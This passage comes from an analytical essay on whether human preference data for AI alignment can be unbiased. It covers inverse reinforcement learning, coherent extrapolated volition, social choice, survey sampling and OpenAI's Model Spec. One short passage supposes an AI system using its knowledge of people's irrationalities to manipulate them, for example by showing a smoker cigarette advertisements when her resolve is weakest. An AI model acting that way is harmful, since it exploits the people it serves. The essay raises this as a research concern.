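Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which prevents an observer from inventing a new bias for every task. However, the observer could still conclude that the person consistently acts against their own goals. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows the true rewards in some of the tasks.

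They tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The twelve kinds of agent included impatient, short-sighted and overconfident ones. The researchers measured how much of the possible true reward one could earn by pursuing the rewards each method inferred.

| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
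| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last method was the worst at finding rewards but the best at predicting actions. When the agent was rational, this method predicted 72.4% of the agent's moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from a rational planner. The planner and reward it learned reproduced the behaviour together, but the reward was nearly worthless by itself. A developer therefore can't check whether a system has learned people's values by testing how well it predicts what they do.

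*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gets close to the maximum score on the same grids. It trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so the network learns the connection without any model of planning. In another test, a simulated robot arm only gestured towards where an object should go. Robots trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures moved the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. The method can also learn from demonstrators that consistently reach for the wrong place, because the training examples show how their movements relate to the goal.

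This removes the need to assume that people are rational, but only if the training examples have correct rewards and people behave the same way when the system is in use. Schwarzer and colleagues knew the rewards because a simulator supplied them. To interpret Dana's behaviour, someone would have to collect thousands of examples of other smokers and judge what each person really values.

Another approach assumes only a limit on how badly people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines the behaviour of several people, none of whom has to be optimal, and keeps every reward compatible with a declared limit for each of them. Suppose a developer declares that Dana makes mistakes on at most three evenings in ten. This rules out the interpretation that she is addicted and wants to quit. A limit of nine evenings would allow it, and her behaviour cannot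 determine which limit is right.

No behavioural model is likely to be exactly right, since a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology, as Skalse and Abate point out. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, in some settings, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

Fitting the model is even harder when people are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that a person's average loss from mistakes eventually disappears. In general, this observer can infer the person's favourite action in each situation but not how the other actions compare. The observer could learn more by assuming noisy rationality, but according to the paper, this assumption ignores the limits of human reasoning.

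Biased behaviour can also be more informative than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The optimist's mistake reveals which reward is larger, at least to an observer who knows the person is an optimist. A developer who removed all biased behaviour from a dataset could therefore lose evidence about values.

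### Testing people instead of watching them

Observers can learn more by changing the situation. Suppose a person plays two slot machines that each pay out half the time, and gradually stops switching between them. An unbiased learner might stop because each new result matters less as evidence accumulates. A learner with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against existing beliefs, might stop because one machine comes to seem much better than the other.

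*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) proposes a test to tell these learners apart. Suppose the unbiased learner correctly thinks the favourite machine pays out 50% of the time, while the biased one thinks 70%. The researcher separately trains each learner on a third machine that pays out 60% of the time, then offers a choice between that machine and the favourite. The unbiased learner should choose the new machine, and the biased one should keep the favourite.

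*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who sees which options a user chooses, but not how they turn out, cannot detect some biases without such a test. Suppose two options succeed 60% and 20% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The options seem to succeed 80% and 60% of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often. In simulations of this kind of bias, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices identified biased users no better than chance.

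Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the observer can make a user's favourite option fail. An unbiased user soon abandons it, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types almost completely. But the test is useless for users who recognise every failure and overlook some successes. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 failures far too disruptive for real users, and think fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

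Their guarantee holds only if the user has one of the kinds of bias in the model and otherwise learns rationally. Without such restrictions, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, because some planner will fit any response to any test. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from what they believe. The common solution is to assume that their beliefs are accurate. A doctor could test this assumption in Dana's case by telling her the true risks of smoking. If she then stopped, the doctor could reasonably conclude that she had been misinformed. If she continued, she might be addicted, or she might like smoking more than she fears the risks.

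### Adding what people say

Dana's statements are a second source of evidence, but they conflict with the first. Her behaviour suggests that smoking serves her values on 80% of evenings, and her statements suggest 0%. Let a be the bias of her behaviour as a measure of θ, and b the bias of her statements. Then

80 = θ + a

0 = θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the two biases differ by 80 points, but it does not determine θ. θ is 80% if her behaviour is unbiased, 0% if her statements are unbiased, and 40% if the two are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions.

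Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over statements as evidence of what people prefer. They call the gap between what people say they would choose and what they do choose "hypothetical bias", a term that implies the statements are at fault. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), many economists rejected stated preferences altogether because of this gap, though economists now use them more often. Most earlier attempts to combine stated preferences with observed choices had to restrict how the two could differ.

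Choices may be less reliable evidence of people's preferences than valuations are. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices between options with people's valuations of those options. If the same stable preferences lie behind both, its results imply that the choices are noisier. Without that assumption, some of the difference could come from preferences that change with the task, as constructed preferences do.

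A commitment made in advance is a third kind of evidence that might settle Dana's case. Suppose that one morning she gives a friend £500 to keep if she smokes again that month. Most people would take this as strong evidence that she wants to quit. That inference assumes she judges better in advance than in the moment, which is plausible for addiction but less so elsewhere. Someone who buys a year's gym membership in January, for example, may be less realistic about exercise then than in March.

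### How people read one another

People regularly interpret one another's mistakes, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they could not get from observation, even with a preference for simple explanations. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

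They illustrate the point with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Her decision fits both goals, even though they are opposites. Friends could probably tell which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only because they assume that she would then act sensibly.

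A developer could ask people to label some behaviour as mistaken and train a system to extend their judgments to new cases. But people do not always agree on what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Dana's doctor might label all eight evenings as mistakes, while a friend who smokes might exempt the two when she was at a party. The developer would have to decide whose labels to use, as with any other preference dataset.

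In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), Armstrong argues that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values, because it can use the irrationalities to exploit people. A system that knew when Dana's resolve was weakest could help her avoid the shops at that hour or show her a cigarette advertisement. Armstrong would rather give systems examples that people have labelled as values. In Dana's case, someone would still have to decide whether to label smoking or quitting as the value.

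## Could a neutral standard remove the need to choose?

Dana's doctor and her friend label the same evenings differently, and a developer who uses their labels has to choose between them. The developer wouldn't have to choose if one standard bound everyone who tries to learn human values, whether or not they chose it. Kelly thinks genuine norms bind people in this way. A developer could try asking everyone everything, counting everyone equally, or keeping only what every reasonable target supports. More ambitious targets are moral truth and what people would want after ideal reflection.

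### Asking everyone everything

Any one random sample can misstate a group's views, but a complete record of everyone's judgments would give exact figures for every group. A developer could look up the views of pensioners, Hindi speakers or a chatbot's users, and nobody would have to choose a population before collecting the data.

A census of opinion is imaginable for a single question, but people can ask a chatbot anything. Suppose a developer settles for a million prompts with ten possible answers each. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so each person would have to make 45 million comparisons. At ten seconds each, that would take more than 14 years without sleep. People's opinions would change in that time, partly because of the comparisons, so the record would mix each person's earlier and later opinions. Someone would also have to pick the prompts and the answers, and either choice can change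 which answer wins. A model could predict most of the comparisons, but then any bias in its predictions would become part of the record.

Nor can anyone survey people who do not exist yet. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that future generations can be included only by proxy, with someone alive now trying to describe what they would want. The developer then has to choose the proxy. Leaving future people out is also a choice, and it could exclude far more people than are now alive.

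Even a complete record of living people would contain conflicts like the one between Dana's words and her smoking. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. Her self-driving car could either copy her driving or ask her how she thinks she should drive. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones, in which the discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6% a year, £100 in ten years is worth about £186 today, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of the variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health. But Baum attributes much of it to the method of measurement, so someone with all these results would still have to choose one.

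### Counting every living person equally

An advantage of equal counting is that it gives no special power to the people who build an AI system. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, writes that the programmers of a superintelligent AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, adds the practical argument that "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that includes everybody who could object to the project, so people who would otherwise fight over whose values count might all accept it.

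A comment on the Arbital page lists other options. Equal weight could go to everyone who has ever lived, to future generations, or to every creature whose wishes one could work out. Weights could also depend on people's present influence. Arbital's answer about animals is that the AI will protect them anyway if living people would decide on reflection to do so. But that makes the animals' interests depend on whether humans care, which a defender of animals might reject.

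Baum calls the question of whose views count at all "standing." About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Leaving them out, as elections do, could skew the results, since young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people. Including them means deciding how to find out what a baby values. Voting on who has standing does not avoid the problem, because someone must first decide who votes. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. If AI systems ever had standing, counting each one equally would give the most influence to whoever made the most copies.

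Even if everyone agrees on who counts, equality does not determine how much a strong preference should count against a weak one. Methods that apply the same rule to every person can choose different answers. Suppose 60 people rate answer A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 10, and 40 rate B two points above A. A wins a vote, but B wins on total points. The developer might worry that people use the scale differently, and stretch each person's ratings so that the preferred answer gets 10 and the other gets 0. Then A wins by 600 points to 400.

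Yudkowsky wants the strength of a preference to matter, so that a strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Baum replies that this requires a way to compare strength between people, and that some values are hard to compare. One person may think heavy pollution should never be allowed, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If neither will trade their value against anything else, both preferences seem infinitely strong. Capping their strength would allow a decision but misrepresent both people's values.

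Some procedures that treat everyone equally are also dangerous. One is a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of deciding everything, which bargainers could use to decide what happens if they fail to agree. A note on the Arbital page credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 to each of them, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For a member of the majority, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Because that is worse than getting nothing, the majority would give all its resources to the 1% in return for a promise to do no harm.

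### Keeping what every reasonable target supports

A developer could avoid choosing between targets by keeping only the judgments on which all the targets agree. For example, if 80% of people in country A and 60% in country B approve of an answer, overall approval lies between 60% and 80% under any weighting, so a majority approves whether the developer weights the countries equally, by population or by number of users.

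A neutral standard could remove much of the need to choose, especially where answers differ mainly in quality. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) defends a "floor" of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them to succeed. It compares them to the philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. Above the floor, it leaves room for people to differ.

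But the more targets the developer considers, the fewer judgments hold for all of them. Suppose each group has a 95% chance of having a majority that favours a particular answer, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 60% for ten groups and 13% for forty. Real groups tend to agree more than this, so the chance would fall more slowly. If every individual counts as a group, only unanimous judgments remain. The developer therefore has to limit the test to reasonable targets, and people disagree about which those are. A company might think it reasonable to weight people by how much they use its product, while its critics might not.

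The proposed floor has the same difficulty with honesty. *Align AI to Our Aspirations* accepts that an idealised humanity might endorse some deceptions meant kindly, and its floor forbids them anyway. That may be a wise rule, but it comes from a decision to exclude one of the possible targets.

Present agreement may also be a poor guide to what people ultimately value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to share moral views, notes that health and wealth are useful for many ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria, but they may disagree once technology can produce endless bliss in people with hardly any preferences left.

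When the targets disagree, the developer gets no guidance, yet a chatbot has to respond somehow to a question about abortion, and even refusing is a response that people disagree about. Arbital advises leaving people alone in such cases, as with pizza toppings, where their wishes would probably never converge. That works for pizza because everyone can have a different one, but not for a street that a city must either close to cars or keep open.

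Filtering also makes the dataset unrepresentative of people's judgments, because the developer keeps only those that people agree on. A model trained on it could score very well on a test filtered the same way and still answer every contested question from whatever it had learned earlier.

### Treating judgments as evidence of moral truth

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, θ could be the moral truth, and a person's judgment would be a reading of it, like a thermometer's reading of the temperature. A developer who wanted moral truth would then look for people who judge well, and might prefer ten of them to a perfectly representative sample of the world's population.

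Working out who judges well is difficult. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no moral question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each person's chance is 40%. Either case could easily produce a split of 61 to 40, so we cannot tell from the labels whether to trust the majority or the minority. Baum makes a similar point about the "wisdom of crowds". Anyone who claims that crowds reach better moral views needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd.

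A thermometer maker can test a thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature is known. The nearest moral equivalent is a question whose answer seems beyond doubt, such as whether slavery is wrong. A developer could give more weight to annotators who get such questions right. This is sensible, but the developer has to assume some moral answers at the start, and annotators who get the easy questions right may not be reliable on hard ones.

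History is not an independent test either. Moral views have moved towards modern ones over the centuries, but as Forethought observes, modern people would naturally see that as improvement. The record is mixed even by modern standards, since factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

Baum doubts that the general signs of good judgment a developer might look for, such as knowledge, consistency and careful argument, reliably lead to better views. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argued at length that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum considers this conclusion worse than the common-sense view that Benatar presumably started with. A reader convinced by Benatar would instead take the example as proof that careful thinkers notice what others miss. Both Baum and this reader are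 judging the method by what they already believe about having children.

A realist can reply that science began in a similar circle, since people improved thermometers and theories of heat together. Moral knowledge might grow in the same way, and the lack of a finished test does not mean there is no truth to find. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks "unbiased" must be meaningless here. If realism is true, a dataset could be unbiased with respect to moral truth even if nobody could confirm it.

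A dataset that is unbiased about what is right could still be biased about what people value. If people value revenge and revenge is wrong, an accurate record of their values is a biased record of what is right. The developer still has to decide which of the two the model should learn. They might differ greatly. Forethought expects that if there is a correct moral view, most people would find it strange and even alien.

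### Asking what people would want on reflection

Ideal reflection is meant to correct people's mistakes while keeping their own values as the target. Philosophers call theories of this kind ideal-adviser or full-information accounts. On these accounts, a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for herself if she fully and vividly understood her circumstances and the lives open to her (Norlin 1995, reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati's work). In Dana's case, θ would be the share of evenings on which a fully informed Dana would want her actual self to smoke.

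Yudkowsky extends the idea to everyone at once. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky meant this as a goal for a superintelligent AI, but it also suggests a definition of biased data, in which labels are biased to the extent that they differ, on average, from what people would choose after such reflection.

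Yudkowsky allows that a person's volition may be unpredictable, which he calls "spread", or contradictory, which he calls "muddle". Someone who would want a banana if they had none, but would not want it once they had it, is muddled about bananas. A person's volition may also be so distant from their present views that they could not understand it. Where spread and muddle are too great, the AI is supposed to stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing.

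Part of the appeal is that people might accept a method without first agreeing on its results. Arbital compares such people to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but are happy to let experiments decide. Many moral disputes seem to rest on factual ones. For instance, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because they disagree about what would happen if it were legal.

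The comparison works only if reflection leads different people, or the same person by different routes, to similar conclusions. Forethought doubts that it would, because people can reflect in many ways. They have to decide how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, and how far to let an argument take them from where they began. Suppose someone reflects with 60% of the weight on principles, then decides whether to change that figure. Because they already trust principles more, they might give them more weight, and then more again, until principles have it all. Starting at 40% might end with all the weight on intuitions. Both endpoints are stable, and the person at each would endorse the procedure that led there.

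The order of arguments could matter too. Suppose a person undecided about eating meat would be convinced by whichever of two opposing books they read first, and would then find the other unpersuasive. They would read the same two books either way, but their final view would depend on which came first.

Choosing the procedure that people would choose after ideal reflection is circular unless someone first specifies what makes reflection ideal. Yudkowsky recognises this problem and accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints. The programmers have to pick a starting definition, and "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He argues that the starting point only has to be good enough, because it could then be rewritten to match humanity's reflected wishes. But this would correct a mistake only if the original procedure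 led people to recognise the mistake.

Some critics go further and reject the idea of a single endpoint. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal assumes a true and coherent set of values exists to be discovered. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes designing AI to support human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing has a coherent endpoint. The 2025 paper's objection is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who thought a grand unifying moral theory unlikely and wanted the AI to leave options open where people's wishes diverge. But the paper is right that his proposal gives people's idealised wishes authority over those they express now.

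Even if each person's reflection led to a single result, different people's results might conflict. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, points out that theories which base moral facts on a community of ideal advisers need a rule for combining the advisers' rankings. We would still have to choose between Borda's rule and its rivals, though the voters would be better informed. Acting only where the advisers agree would avoid that choice, but would again leave contested questions unanswered.

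The advisers might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish at heart, their reflected wishes might strip the other 20% of any say. Arbital suggests using the reflected wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, to approve or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again without the parts of people's reflected wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. This might be a sensible precaution, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

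It is also unclear why an ideal adviser's wishes should matter to the actual person. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an adviser who knows everything might care about very different things. Another comment on the Arbital page describes the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfected adviser might find ordinary life so poor by comparison that it would recommend death. The commenter suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could actually acquire, so that it would see them as misinformed but not hopeless. That makes the advice easier to accept, but somebody still has to decide which knowledge and skills the person could acquire.

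The theory is most convincing in cases like Fred's, where correcting his belief about the boxes helps him get the diamond he wants. Dana may know everything about the risks of smoking and still want a cigarette, while also wishing she didn't want one. Yudkowsky would give weight to her wish to be a different kind of person. But the craving and the wish are both her desires, and more information may not show which should take priority.

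A developer could still test a modest version of the idea. Annotators might compare two medical answers, read a summary of the evidence, and choose again. The share who prefer each answer after reading is a definite quantity that a survey could estimate without bias. But that share would depend on who wrote the summary and how long people had to think about it.

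## Is it enough to be unbiased relative to a stated target?

To be unbiased, a survey of people who have just read a medical summary needs only a target stated clearly enough to test, not a neutral standard. One could reply to every doubt about unbiased data that "unbiased" has only ever meant unbiased relative to a stated target.

### The relative definition

A target for human judgments has four parts: a population, a construct, a set of questions and a rule for combining the answers. Let y(i, q) be the answer that person i would give to question q, under a stated way of measuring the construct. If g is the combining rule, the target quantity is

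θ = g(the answers y(i, q) of everyone in the population to every question in the set)

As with any estimate, the data are unbiased for this target if the procedure behind them gives θ on average over repeated samples.

In the survey on short answers, the population might be a country's adults, the questions might be a thousand typical requests, and the rule might be to take the share of all choices that favour the short answer. Randomly sampling people and questions is then enough if the construct is what people choose, but not if it is what helps them.

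The combining rule matters because the same data can be unbiased under one rule and biased under another. Suppose 52% of adults prefer answer A to answer B, and a company asks 101 of them at random. The share who prefer A averages 52% across such samples, so it is an unbiased estimate of the population share. But if the company keeps only the majority's choice, about a third of such samples will give B, even though the correct result is A.

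### A guarantee from the sampling design

Official statisticians have defined bias relative to a stated target since the 1930s. They give each member of a population a known chance of selection, πᵢ, which must be above zero, and divide each sampled answer yᵢ by πᵢ. Person i adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the estimated total with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so their expected contribution is yᵢ. The expected value of the estimated total is therefore the true total.

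The sample can look very different from the population. Suppose a town has 900 people in a majority group, 60% of whom approve of an answer, and 100 in a minority group, 20% of whom approve. A developer randomly samples 90 people from each group, so each person's chance of selection is 0.1 in the majority and 0.9 in the minority. On average, 54 people from the majority and 18 from the minority will approve, which is 40% of the sample. Dividing each group's count by its chance of selection gives 540 + 20 = 560 people, which matches the true approval rate of 56%.

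*Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) describes this kind of inference as valid by construction, because it relies only on a sampling design that the statisticians chose. In work on design-unbiased learning for official statistics, Zhang and colleagues extend the guarantee to learning algorithms. In their setting, an agency knows some features of every case in a population but the outcome only for a random sample. It splits the sample at random many times, each time training an algorithm on one part and testing it on the rest. Each test set is a random sample of the cases outside the training set, so the average test error is an unbiased estimate of the average error on unsampled cases. The agency subtracts this error from its predictions, and the correction works even if the algorithm is a poor model of the world.

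They tried it on 10,000 satellite images, estimating what share showed coffee fields from samples of 200. With one choice of image features, a standard algorithm's estimates were 1.8 percentage points too low on average. After correction they were 0.1 points too low, a difference that chance could explain. But the algorithm's accuracy at classifying single images fell from 94.4% to 92.2%. With better features, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

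Getting a total right and getting each case right are different goals. Suppose 20% of people want a blunt answer, and a chatbot cannot tell who they are. If it always gives the gentle answer, it suits 80% of people but misrepresents the population. If it gives the blunt answer at random 20% of the time, it matches the population's shares but suits only 68% of people on average. A developer who promises an unbiased model has to say which goal they mean. Zhang and colleagues make no promise about single cases and leave open whether unbiased prediction for a single case would be sensible.

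Their guarantee is hard to get for preference data. PRISM, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena rely on volunteers or on paid workers who chose to take part, so nobody knows each person's chance of selection. For some people, such as those in India who speak only Hindi, that chance was zero. Developers can still state a target for such data, but their claim to have met it depends on assumptions about the people who did not take part.

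### Necessary and impossible

Gaël Varoquaux, a machine learning researcher who works on health data, holds that unbiased data are both necessary and impossible. They are necessary to avoid failures like that of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen but work badly on dark skin. In *AI for health* (2025), Varoquaux traces this and similar failures to clinical studies that included too few people from the affected groups.

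Some argue that unbiased data is impossible because every dataset results from past choices about whom to measure, what to measure and how to treat people. A model trained on past salaries will predict lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men. Someone who compares people after two days in hospital with people who stayed at home will conclude that hospitals are dangerous, because sick people go to hospital. Correcting for such choices requires deciding what the data should have shown. For salaries, this includes ethical questions, such as whether Olympic gymnasts should earn as much as footballers.

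Varoquaux concludes that there is no absolute notion of unbiased data, only data well suited to a particular goal. Read this way, the two claims do not mean that nobody can build good health AI, as they would if taken literally. Health AI needs data that suit its purpose, and only data that are unbiased for every purpose are impossible.

Unbiasedness is one of several desirable properties. A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one, as with partial pooling, so the data and methods that best suit a developer's stated target may be biased even for that target.

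### What a preference dataset would have to declare

Under the relative definition, every dataset is unbiased for some target. A company could collect whatever data was cheapest, describe its target as the views of "people who completed our survey", and truthfully call the data unbiased. Calling data unbiased is therefore informative only if the company states the target separately from the data, preferably before collecting it, and explains why the target matters.

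Researchers already have templates for part of this. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) lists questions for documenting data from online platforms. The questions cover which construct the data are meant to measure, which of its dimensions the measure leaves out, the target population, and any excluded people. They also cover how annotators were recruited, instructed and paid, and how several annotations became one label. Documentation for a preference dataset should also describe the mix of prompts and the source of the answers, since both can change which answer annotators prefer.

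OpenAI published a dataset in August 2025 that is a good test. The company had asked people around the world how its models should behave, to compare their views with the Model Spec, its public description of intended behaviour. The right-hand column follows OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which announced the data.

| Declaration | OpenAI's 2025 dataset |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding changes to make to the Model Spec |
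| Population | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the US; no target population named |
| Selection | Participants had to read English; no known chances of selection |
| Construct | Each person's own view of how a model should respond |
| Measurement | Ranking four answers, with written reasons and scores on set criteria |
| Prompts | Artificial ones, chosen because the ideal response may be subjective |
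| Answers | Three generated to cover different realistic opinions, and one from GPT-4o |
| Combining rule | A focus on preferences shared across participants, followed by internal review |

Most of the entries are clear, and OpenAI lists the small sample, the English requirement and the choice of prompts as limitations. But the population is unclear, because OpenAI mentions both "all of humanity" and "all the people we serve", which are different groups. The participants are not a random sample of either.

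The headline result, that participants agreed with the Spec about 80% of the time, depends on the mix of prompts. Agreement was high on honesty and lower on political and sexual content. Suppose it was 90% on two thirds of the prompts and 60% on the rest, for an average of 80%. With equal numbers of each kind, the same people would agree 75% of the time. The figure also depends on an AI model that ranked the answers according to the Spec. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretation of the Spec, and that no unbiased interpretation is feasible because the Spec leaves so much open.

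However, the dataset may not need to be unbiased for its declared purpose. Someone looking for passages that people object to needs a wide range of objections more than an exact percentage for each. Readers can tell from the declared purpose that the data can support "some participants objected to this rule" far better than "80% of people agree with the Spec".

A declaration should also record the downsides of each choice and who bears them, as the Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* proposes. Its running example is an AI assistant that learns from past peer reviews. Counting every review equally is efficient but gives the most influence to people who write many reviews, who tend to be senior researchers. This is correct if the target is the average review, but not if it is the average reviewer. Most entries in the table are choices about values, but the course's claim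 that every technical choice in preference learning is one seems too strong, since two algorithms can reach the same scores and differ only in speed.

### The regress

Someone still has to choose the target, and for human values that choice is a value judgment. A developer can't avoid it by surveying people about which target they favour, because that survey also needs a population, a construct, questions and a rule for combining the answers. Choosing those by survey would require another survey, and so on.

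Voting on the rule does not stop the regress, because the developer also needs a rule for counting the votes. In the earlier example, country A had 90% of the people and country B had 70% of the chatbot's users. Suppose everyone in A wants to weight people by population and everyone in B wants to weight them by use. If the developer counts the vote by population, weighting by population wins by 90 to 10. If the developer counts it by use, weighting by use wins by 70 to 30. Counting the countries equally produces a tie.

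All statistics start from a choice. Official figures usually count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work recently, and economists can argue about that definition while agreeing on whether a survey estimates the resulting number without bias. The same is true of preferences, which is a good reason to think that "unbiased relative to a stated target" is coherent. But economists don't run the survey to find out how to define unemployment. People's values include views about how much weight each person's view deserves, so a developer who fixes the weights beforehand has already answered part of the question they were using the data to answer.

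Baum sorts the decisions into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out their views) and aggregation (how to combine them). Some developers hope to avoid making ethical decisions by having an AI system learn ethics from society, which Baum calls the "abstention" justification. Baum replies that designers must make all three decisions before the system can learn anything. If a self-driving car learns from its passengers, they have standing, but other people who breathe its exhaust don't. (One study found that programming alone could change such a car's energy efficiency by 13%.) Microsoft's chatbot Tay was designed to give standing to whoever talked to it on Twitter, and those users soon taught it to be obscene.

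Baum's analysis identifies the choices but leaves them to designers, so the regress ends only where a designer decides to end it. This gives designers less reason to prefer learned values over ones they select directly. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum adds that people could manipulate society's values to bias the AI systems that learn from them. A stated target may make this easier. If a campaign group knew that a developer weighted people by how much they chatted with its AI, it could tell its members to chat more.

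### Fair procedures, public input and written rules

The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed a different stopping point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He thinks the task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than to find the true morality. Candidates include principles that many traditions already share (such as human rights), principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and principles chosen through a democratic process.

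This could end the regress in practice, just as people who lose an election usually accept the result without agreeing with it. The regress remains in theory, because people also disagree about which procedures are fair and what those procedures imply. John Rawls thought people ignorant of their own position would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare. In the college chatbot example, Rawls's view would favour telling students about the grant for low-income families. On Harsanyi's view, the answer would depend on how much the grant helps them compared with how much it bothers everyone else.

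OpenAI's survey sought public input on written principles. Participants could influence the Spec, but OpenAI chose the participants and the prompts, interpreted the results, and adopted some proposals while deferring or rejecting others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. So the company still makes the choice, but it published the data, so others can reweight the answers and argue for a different conclusion.

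The Model Spec goes further by writing the target down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public target helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It also argues that a more intelligent model could not work out the right behaviour just from an instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence does not determine how to trade one value against another. Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Spec, and a group from several departments approves them.

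In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This arrangement is a rule for combining conflicting instructions. It also reduces the need for a single target, because users can change many of the defaults. But OpenAI has acknowledged that defaults are powerful, and someone has to set them for the people who never change them.

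OpenAI's new Model Spec also takes a position on ideal reflection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Spec's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but must not treat its prediction of their later view as their decision. In this report's terms, the target is what people decide after a chance to reflect, not what a model thinks they would decide.

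Mowshowitz observes that few people would object to the five values, but that the values often conflict, so the important question is how to trade them off. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. If so, the Spec gives a definite target only for easy cases. Annotators who apply it could be unbiased where its meaning is clear, but where two values conflict and the Spec does not rank them, there is no θ for their labels to match.

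A published specification therefore doesn't end the regress either. It replaces the question "what do people value?" with a different one, "what has OpenAI approved?", which has a more definite answer. Its advantage is that outsiders can object to a particular sentence, although OpenAI decides whether an objection succeeds. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

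### Two official demands

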